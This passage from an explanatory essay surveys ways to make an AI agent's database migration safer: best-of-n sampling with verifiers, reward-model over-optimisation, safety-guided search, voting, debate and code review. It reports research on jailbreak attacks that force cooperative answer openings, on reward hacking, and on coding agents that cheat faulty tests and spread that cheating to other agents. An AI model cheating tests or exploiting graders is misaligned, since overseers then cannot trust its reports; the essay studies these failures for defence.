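1. The operator gives the model the same instructions *n* times. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it writes *n* different scripts.
2. A verifier scores each script for safety.
3. The software keeps the script with the highest score.
4. If even that score is too low, the agent changes nothing and asks for help.

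The standard version stops after step 3. A high-stakes action also needs step 4, because the best of thirty scripts can still be bad.

Suppose each script has a probability *p* of being unsafe, independently of the others, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The chance that all *n* scripts are unsafe is then *p*^*n*. If *p* is 5%, that is 0.25% for two scripts and about one in 3 million for five. Even in those cases, step 4 prevents the agent from running an unsafe script, so it runs none.

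### The floor set by the verifier

Real verifiers pass some unsafe scripts and reject some safe ones. Let *b* be the share of unsafe scripts that the verifier passes, and *a* the share of safe scripts that it passes. Among the scripts that pass, the unsafe share is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*).

If 5% of migration scripts are unsafe (*p*), and the check passes 10% of unsafe scripts (*b*) and 95% of safe ones (*a*), then out of 10,000 scripts, 500 are unsafe, and 50 of those pass. Of the 9,500 safe scripts, 9,025 pass. So 50 of the 9,075 passing scripts are unsafe, or 0.55%, which is about one-ninth of the rate without the check.

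The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula, so a script that passes is no safer for being one of thirty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a fuller version. If *s* is the chance that a single script passes, the chance that the agent ends up running a safe one is

(safe share of passing scripts) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*).

The second factor is the chance that at least one script passes. In the example, *s* is 90.75%, so a second script helps only in the 9% of cases where the first fails the check.

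An operator with 5 dollars should therefore be wary of spending most of it on drafts. At the earlier prices, thirty scripts cost about 4 dollars, which leaves less than 4 cents to check each one. That pays for reading the script and writing a few hundred tokens about it. Three scripts cost about 40 cents, which leaves roughly 1.50 dollars per script, enough for about 30,000 tokens of analysis. If the closer reading cut *b* from 10% to 1%, the unsafe share of passing scripts would fall from 0.55% to 0.06%. Whether closer reading helps that much depends on the verifier, and using several verifiers helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes.

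Extra candidates do help an operator that wants to be stricter. Suppose it raises the passing score until only 1% of unsafe scripts pass, which also rejects half of the safe ones. The unsafe share of passing scripts falls to about 0.1%. With a single draft, the agent would have no script to run in more than half of migrations, but with ten drafts this would happen in only about one in 600.

Iyengar found this pattern in a coding agent's recorded attempts at 492 real software problems. With one attempt per problem, using a language model as a verifier to reject doubtful fixes lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and the agent had no others to offer. Iyengar's planning method, which estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled examples, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. An operator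 that cares mainly about safety would keep the verifier even for one attempt and accept the loss of some correct fixes.

### When candidates fail together

The calculation so far assumes that every script is equally likely to be unsafe. In practice some tasks are much harder than others, and a model that fails once on a hard task will probably fail again. In Iyengar's example from mathematics, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, succeeds on 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

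This can make a large *n* dangerous. Suppose the 5% of scripts that are unsafe all come from 5% of migrations, which contain a trap that the model always misses, so every script for those migrations is unsafe and every other script is safe. The agent keeps drafting until a script passes the same verifier as before or it reaches its limit. The table shows how often the agent runs an unsafe script.

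| Most scripts the agent may draft | Risk spread evenly over migrations | Risk concentrated in 5% of migrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 0.55% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 0.55% | 4.8% |

In the concentrated case, each new draft gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. After thirty drafts it has nearly always made one, so the check barely reduces the risk. The true risk probably lies between the two columns, since a verifier that correctly rejects one script because of a trap will often reject the next for the same reason.

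Repeated rejection is a warning sign. If the verifier rejects the first two scripts, the chance that the migration is dangerous rises from 5% to about 94% in the concentrated case. The agent should then stop and ask for help, even though it still has most of its budget.

### Five attempts or fewer

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming problems. Models wrote solutions, and the problems' original tests served as the verifier. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which passing solutions were correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

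A correct solution scored 1 point, and a faulty one that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on how harmful the researchers assumed a bug would be. If no solution passed, the score was 0. Computation carried no penalty, so the only reason to stop generating candidates early was the risk of accepting a bug.

When the harm from a bug was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models compared. When bugs were more harmful, the best limit was sometimes zero, meaning that the model should not have tried at all. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a passing solution was more likely to be faulty. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of faulty solutions rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama models, it rose slowly enough that the best limit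 was often much higher when bugs did little harm.

Under the same scoring, if a bad payments migration does *C* times as much harm as a good one does good, running a passing script is worthwhile only when its chance of being unsafe is below 1/(1 + *C*). If 0.55% of passing scripts are unsafe, running one is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 180. A company that could lose millions from a migration worth a few thousand dollars shouldn't run the script based on this verifier alone.

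Stroebl and colleagues also found that a weak model can't always match a strong one by making more attempts. Some models' passing solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison. No number of attempts could close that gap, so the compute would have been better spent on a stronger model.

Later work has confirmed and refined the basic limit. Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models and found that stronger models' mistakes pass the tests more often. GPT-4o's wrong solutions passed 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. This fits the earlier result because GPT-4o produces far fewer wrong solutions, but they are more plausible. In the formula, a better model lowers *p* and raises *b*, so an operator that upgrades its agent has to measure its verifier's error rates again. The operator can recalibrate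 a verifier that gives a score by moving its threshold, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold. In Iyengar's experiments with 19 scoring models, recalibration removed the difference between a stronger and a weaker model.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, are more optimistic. They had a model draw many random answers and then check its own work, and its results kept improving as they scaled this up. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, reasoned better than OpenAI's o1-preview. Spending compute on checking as well as sampling can improve *a* and *b* as well as *n*. But a wrong answer in such a test scores no worse than a missing one, so the results don't show that drawing many answers is safe when errors do serious harm.

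### Over-optimising the scorer

Many verifiers score each candidate instead of simply passing or failing it. Developers often use a reward model, which is trained to predict how good people would find an output. Keeping the highest-scoring script creates another problem, because the scorer may have overrated it. The more scripts compete, the more the winner's score tends to come from overrating. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

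The number of candidates determines which of the scorer's judgements matter. Rank everything the model might write by score, and let *u* be a candidate's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of *n* candidates has a position below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*^*n*. With 64 candidates, the winner therefore comes from the top 1% of scores about half of the time (1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%). A scorer can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in that top 1%, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*

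The same reasoning gives the standard measure of how far best-of-n moves a model away from its usual behaviour. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical, and it grows as the new one favours outputs that were rare under the old one. Under best-of-n, an output at position *u* becomes *n*·*u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

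log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The formula gives 0.19 for 2 candidates, 2.4 for 30, and 5.9 for 1,000. The value grows slowly because each doubling of *n* adds at most about 0.7. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the divergence can never exceed 0.69, however many candidates it generates. The formula is nearly exact when the candidates rarely include duplicates, which is probably true for scripts of 2,000 tokens.

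A small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, but since *u* is at most 1, the factor inside it shows that best-of-n can make any kind of output at most *n* times as likely as before. If one script in 100,000 contains a flaw that wrongly earns it a top score, the script chosen from thirty candidates has at most a 0.03% chance of containing that flaw, while the script chosen from 100,000 probably would contain it.

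### How often this happens

Gui and colleagues worked out what happens as *n* grows if a score equals the true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, adding candidates keeps improving the winner. If very large errors are more common than that, the gains may level off, or the winner may eventually be no better than a candidate picked at random. If the scorer's errors are largest on bad outputs, the winner can be worse than a random pick. This last case seems realistic when someone has disguised a security flaw as good code.

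The problem appears to be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model in public data, with 32 responses to each prompt, and found few failures in the top scores. However, all of those failures were in code generation, which a migration also involves. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates when the scorer received the question along with the answers. When the same scorer received only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and had fallen 6 percentage points by 256. A verifier for the migration should likewise receive the instructions and the database structure along with the script.

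Best-of-n can also become riskier as candidates are added if the operator first filters for safety and then picks the remaining response that scores highest on a different measure. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested this with 714 harmful requests and 256 responses to each. One model removed the responses it judged unsafe, a reward model picked the best of the rest, and a separate classifier labeled the selected response safe or unsafe. With one reward model, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%.

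The filter and the responses were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the two reward models ranked the unsafe responses that the filter missed. The first model tended to rank them above the safe ones. Something similar could happen if an operator filtered migration scripts for safety and then ran the fastest. A script that skips the backup is faster than one that makes it, so choosing by speed would favour the unsafe scripts that the filter missed.

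### Corrected selection rules

The simplest correction is to limit *n*. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of the winner has at most one turning point as *n* grows. An operator with past candidates whose outcomes are known can therefore look for the peak and set *n* there. Gui and colleagues do this with half of their labelled data and use the other half to confirm that the limit helps. They warn against assuming that quality will keep rising beyond the largest *n* tested, since a flaw that affects one output in 1,000 will rarely appear among 32 candidates.

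Other rules favour the highest score less strongly. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to e^(*λ* × score). At *λ* = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and at very large values the highest-scoring one is always picked. Khalaf and colleagues tested this rule on 60,000 responses, after corrupting the top 5% of scores so that higher scores in that range meant worse responses. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen *λ* gave results about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n.

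Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the selection can favour outputs that the model rarely produces, because the scorer rates those least reliably. They proved that their rule doesn't get worse as *n* grows, while ordinary best-of-n eventually does. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but levelled off under their rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises such rules as too conservative because they also exclude unusual outputs that are better. Its own method, which also disfavours unfamiliar outputs, kept improving with more candidates.

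Ordinary best-of-n may still be good enough with a suitable *n*. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judged methods by how often their output beats a typical output when the two are compared. By this standard, well-tuned best-of-n does as well as any method can, provided that the scorer usually ranks pairs of outputs correctly. It still gets worse if *n* is too large, so they also propose a simple variant that doesn't. But a method that wins most comparisons may occasionally choose a disastrous output, so this standard is less suitable for high-stakes actions such as database migrations than for chatbots.

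None of these rules can remove unsafe candidates that the verifier has passed. Wachi and colleagues built a cautious rule for their filtered setting and proved a limit on the danger that holds for any *n*. Yet with the better of their two reward models, the rule chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n. For high-stakes actions, an operator could set a strict safety threshold and then pick at random among the scripts that pass. This gives up some quality, but an unsafe script that passes is no more likely to be picked than a safe one. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) also uses a safety threshold, because maximizing a safety score can make a model so cautious that its reasoning suffers.

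### Choosing one action at a time

Agents can also apply best-of-n to each step. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), an agent proposes several next actions, a verifier judges each one several times, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score. Eight proposals with four judgements each would need 8 calls to the agent's model and 32 to the verifier for a single step, so the method suits a few selected steps better than every step of a session.

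A method that uses less compute is to check one proposal and ask for another only if the verifier rejects it. *SafeBranch* (2026) describes such a loop, in which the agent also receives the reason its last proposal failed. With three retries, one step can take four proposals and four checks. Each check took about 4.7 seconds, so the checks alone can add about 19 seconds. If every proposal fails, the agent carries out the last one anyway. That may be tolerable in a simulated household, but an agent working on a payments database should stop instead.

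### Search guided by safety scores

Best-of-n scores only finished candidates, so it uses as much compute on a script that goes wrong in the first line as on a good one. Tree search scores unfinished candidates and continues only the promising ones. Beam search, a common form, keeps a fixed number of partial texts, tries several continuations of each, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Monte Carlo tree search, another form, explores possible continuations before it commits to one.

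In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that tree search did worse than best-of-n for safety, although it has worked well for reasoning problems. They attacked Llama 3 8B by forcing its answers to harmful requests to begin with cooperative words, such as "Step 1", and then let it write up to 32 more tokens. With about 90 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations) of compute per request, the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

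The main reason is the compute spent on scoring. Best-of-n calls the scorer once per finished answer, whereas tree search calls it for every continuation at every step. When beam search tried four continuations at each step instead of two, attacks succeeded 56% of the time instead of 78%, but compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Even a scorer with an eighth of the main model's parameters added a lot of compute because the search called it so often. Safety questions also have no single right answer, so the search can't use agreement between samples to choose a response.

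SAFFRON-1 replaces the ordinary scorer, which reads a partial text and returns one number, with one that returns a number for every possible next token. Comparing 50 possible next tokens then takes one call instead of 50. Qiu and colleagues trained the new scorer to imitate the ordinary one on 4 million labelled tokens, and most of its predictions came within 1 point of the original scores on a scale from −10 to 10. The search excludes tokens missing from the scorer's training data, because their ratings would be arbitrary. It also reuses stored computation for the opening words that partial texts share.

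To bring attack success down to about 40%, SAFFRON-1 needed around 60 TFLOP, while best-of-n, the strongest alternative, needed around 190. With equal compute on the full set of requests, attacks succeeded 40.9% of the time against SAFFRON-1 and 58.2% against best-of-n. Without any defence, they succeeded 89.7% of the time. The gains continued as the search kept more partial texts:

| Partial texts kept | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
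|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 82.7% | 66.7% | 49.7% | 33.6% |

The model uses about half a TFLOP to write 32 tokens, plus the compute to read the request. A budget of 60 TFLOP is therefore up to about 120 times as much, close to the factor of 100 in Gooen's proposal. Searching with that budget more than halved the success rate of a very effective attack on a small model, but two attacks in five still worked. The trained classifiers that Anthropic tested in 2025 stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts for about 24% more compute. The attacks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but an operator should clearly add such a classifier before spending compute on a search.

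*ReasoningGuard* (2025) uses a much lighter method. It inserts a short safety reminder into the model's reasoning, samples several continuations and keeps the one with the most sustained focus on safety. This adds only about 9% to the running time because the extra samples cover just a short stretch of the reasoning.

Guided search can also over-optimise its scorer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that search beats repeated sampling when samples are few but eventually falls behind as they increase, because the imperfect verifier discards partial solutions that would have led to correct answers. Wachi and colleagues suspect that search could amplify a safety filter's errors more than best-of-n does, because it steers every step towards high scores. They did not test this.

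The operator also needs control over how the model chooses each token, which customers who rent a model usually don't have. Models that divide text into tokens differently need different scorers. Partial scripts are also hard to judge, because a command that deletes a table may be the correct last step of a migration or a disaster, depending on whether earlier lines copied the data and whether a condition after it limits what it removes. For the payments migration, it makes more sense to let the model finish a few scripts and spend the rest of the 5 dollars on checking them.

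## Second opinions: voting and debate among models

An operator can have several models judge the migration script and follow the majority verdict instead of relying on one verifier. This works very well if the judges' mistakes are unrelated. But language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies developed them.

### How majority voting works

Suppose that *n* judges, an odd number, each err with probability *p*, independently of one another. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them are wrong:

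C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. The chance of a wrong majority is the sum of these terms for every *k* above *n*/2. For five judges who each err 5% of the time, it is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each judge's 5% error rate comes from cases that all the judges get wrong, perhaps because a misleading comment in the script fools them. In that 1% of cases, the majority is wrong however many judges there are.

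| Judges | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, one point shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% |

With five judges, the small shared error makes a wrong majority about nine times as likely. Four more judges then barely help.

Requiring all five judges to approve a script before the operator runs it doesn't solve this. If each judge misses 5% of unsafe scripts independently, all five miss only about one in 3 million, but with the shared error they still miss 1%. The stricter rule also blocks more good work. If each judge independently rejects 5% of safe scripts, the rule blocks 23% of them.

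### Independently written programs

Engineers used this kind of voting long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

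In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent.

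Students from both universities made the same mistakes in the harder geometry. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the program used limited precision.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. They failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected by chance.

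Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a group of three failed 131. But the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the single-program average. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An operator should therefore clarify its instructions before adding more judges.

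### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer. The most accurate models, which an operator would most want as judges, may therefore be the least independent.

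Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. The estimate uses *φ*, the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*φ*, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

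The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best judge alone was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

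Having the judges reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.456. Combining longer reasoning with voting may therefore help less than an operator would expect from testing each alone.

Correlations between pairs of judges also aren't enough to determine how often all the judges fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%.

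When models had to write their own answers to 79 science questions, they all failed the same 10, but when they chose from a list, they never all failed the same question. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the risk of shared errors in open-ended work such as writing a migration script.

Often at least one model gives the right answer, but a majority vote can still choose a wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

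### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked best on very small decisions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

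The researchers used a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For each move, they sampled answers until one answer led every other by three votes. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* first with probability

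*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, taking a single answer per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead would reduce this to about one error, and a three-vote lead to about 0.001. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

Most moves needed only three answers, so voting roughly tripled the compute. The required vote lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. This efficiency depends on the errors being nearly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both.

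The steps also have to be small. Suppose one call handled 500 moves and got each right 99% of the time. Fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely correct, so matching votes would be rare. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the compute needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. They also gave the model the strategy, so it never had to plan.

Even in this uniform task, a few moves were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. The researchers discarded answers that were badly formatted or exceeded 750 tokens, because these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

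For a payments migration, software can't simply count matching scripts, because two correct scripts can differ in almost every line. But the operator can have models vote on small questions with definite answers, such as whether any other program still reads a column that the script would delete. The operator can also check many of those answers directly against the database.

### Debate before a judge

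In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. For the migration, one model would argue that the script is safe, and another would look for the strongest reasons not to run it.

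Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in half of the cases. An operator that asks its agent to justify its own script is using a similar setup. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges agreed more often with more capable advisers and became less accurate as a result.

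*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

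After a debate, the share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar difference for claims about COVID-19, with 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after a single adviser. Debate therefore seems to help people, but in Carro and colleagues' trial they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

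The results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate. Sonnet's accuracy also fell after advice from a single adviser, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate did not clearly beat the adviser. Carro and colleagues retested Sonnet with both methods after giving it true or false beliefs about the topics, and again found no significant difference between the methods.

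They also tried panels of judges. When they combined people's separate verdicts after a debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Panels of seven AI judges did not do significantly better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Sonnet to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges tended to join the majority. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges changed their verdicts more often when they were right than when they were wrong. An operator should therefore collect verdicts separately and count them, without asking the judges to agree.

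A debate also needs a capable critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that debate without special training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's own experiments, using debate to train a model on mathematics problems reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. In early tests, critics that could write at any length won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. The migration budget would allow far longer arguments, but they might make the judge's decision worse.

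### Debate compared with a vote

"Multi-agent debate" also describes a different procedure, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This often does better than a single answer but uses more compute. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gain.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three models with a vote among nine separate answers from one model. Debate did no better than voting on three sets of problems and scored 2.3 percentage points lower on a fourth. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange, so further rounds mostly wasted compute. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their answers on their own generally did as well as models that debated.

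Debate has done better in some studies. In *MADIAVE* (2025), where models inferred unstated features of products, debate scored 87.9% and a majority vote 86.7%, with ten model calls each. *RedDebate* (2025) found that debate reduced unsafe answers more than self-criticism did with the same number of output tokens. Debate may be more useful when one model can point out a danger that another has overlooked. For a yes-or-no question about the migration, separate votes are simpler and probably at least as good.

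### When agents see one another's work

Exchanging answers can also spread misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could report the fault, accept the failure, or break its instructions by writing code that cheated to pass.

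When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid varied the record while keeping the models and the rule against cheating the same. This is strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat caused more agents to cheat.

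An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 34% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six others, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after one planted agent began cheating, 30% of agents cheated when honest agents gave no warnings, compared with 12% when they did.

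If these agents voted on whether a shortcut was acceptable, their votes would mostly repeat what they had seen in the record. An operator should therefore start each judge in a new conversation, show it only the script and the rules, and hide the other verdicts. Vaid's results support using a new conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of agents without that history. When a new agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

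Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may differ in other work. The rates also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### What models from different developers add and cost

Because models differ in this way, an operator might choose judges from several developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can help. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

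*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one comparison of 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At these correlations, two judges that each miss 5% of unsafe scripts would both miss 2.0% of them if they came from the same family and 1.5% if they came from different families. Independent judges would both miss 0.25%.

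The measured benefit was smaller. Pairs from the same family accepted 9.8% of false claims together, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Differences in accuracy mattered more, since the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Under the formula, diversity should matter more among very accurate judges, because the correlation term then makes up most of the total.

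Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The operator asks each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "this script changes a customer's balance" and "this script changes no customer's balance". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. This method exposed 30% to 78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test. It can't expose a shared error if both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

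A mixed panel works only if its members are about equally good. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models on hard questions, and the majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When the models were similarly accurate, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points. Kohli found that in each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two judges came from different developers. An operator therefore has to measure whether its candidates make the same errors, and can't assume that models from different developers err independently.

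Outside judges also cost more, because they can't reuse text that the agent's own model has already processed. At the earlier prices, reading 30,000 tokens costs 30 cents for a new model and 3 cents for the agent's own. Writing 2,000 tokens of output adds 10 cents for either. Five judges from other developers with similar prices would cost 2 dollars, compared with 65 cents for five more samples from the agent's model. With a history of 300,000 tokens, the outside judges would cost more than 15 dollars, three times the migration's whole budget. Each additional developer also receives the company's confidential material.

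Giving each judge only the script, the database structure and the rules avoids most of this cost. If these total 10,000 tokens, an outside judge costs about 20 cents. By Kohli's formula, three judges are worth 1.7 votes and nine are worth 2.2, so the last six would cost $1.20 and add only half a vote. The operator could instead use three strong judges for 60 cents and spend the rest on checks that don't depend on another model's judgment.

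## Checking the work: critics, code review and formal proof

Finding a fault in a piece of work can take much less compute than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, an agent writing a migration script has to get every line right, while a critic needs to find only one case where it fails.

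Suppose the script builds a new table by matching each payment to a customer record. A critic might suspect that this drops payments by guests, who have no customer record. It can check by running a short query to count those payments. If there are 312, the critic has found a serious fault using only a few hundred tokens. Nobody has to trust the critic's judgement, because anyone can run the query again.

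This advantage disappears when the script has no faults. A critic that finds nothing has checked only for the faults it considered, and ruling out every possible fault can take far more work than writing the script did. The advantage also shrinks when a fault depends on something the critic can't see, or when the same model writes and reviews the script and overlooks the same things both times.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

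*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer reads pull requests (proposed changes to a program) and comments on any faults it finds. By October 2025 it was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. CriticGPT (June 2024), an earlier OpenAI model that wrote criticisms of ChatGPT's code, influenced the reviewer's design, but it dealt with simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

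Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can't tell how the change affects the rest of the program. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (all of a project's files) and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved it further.

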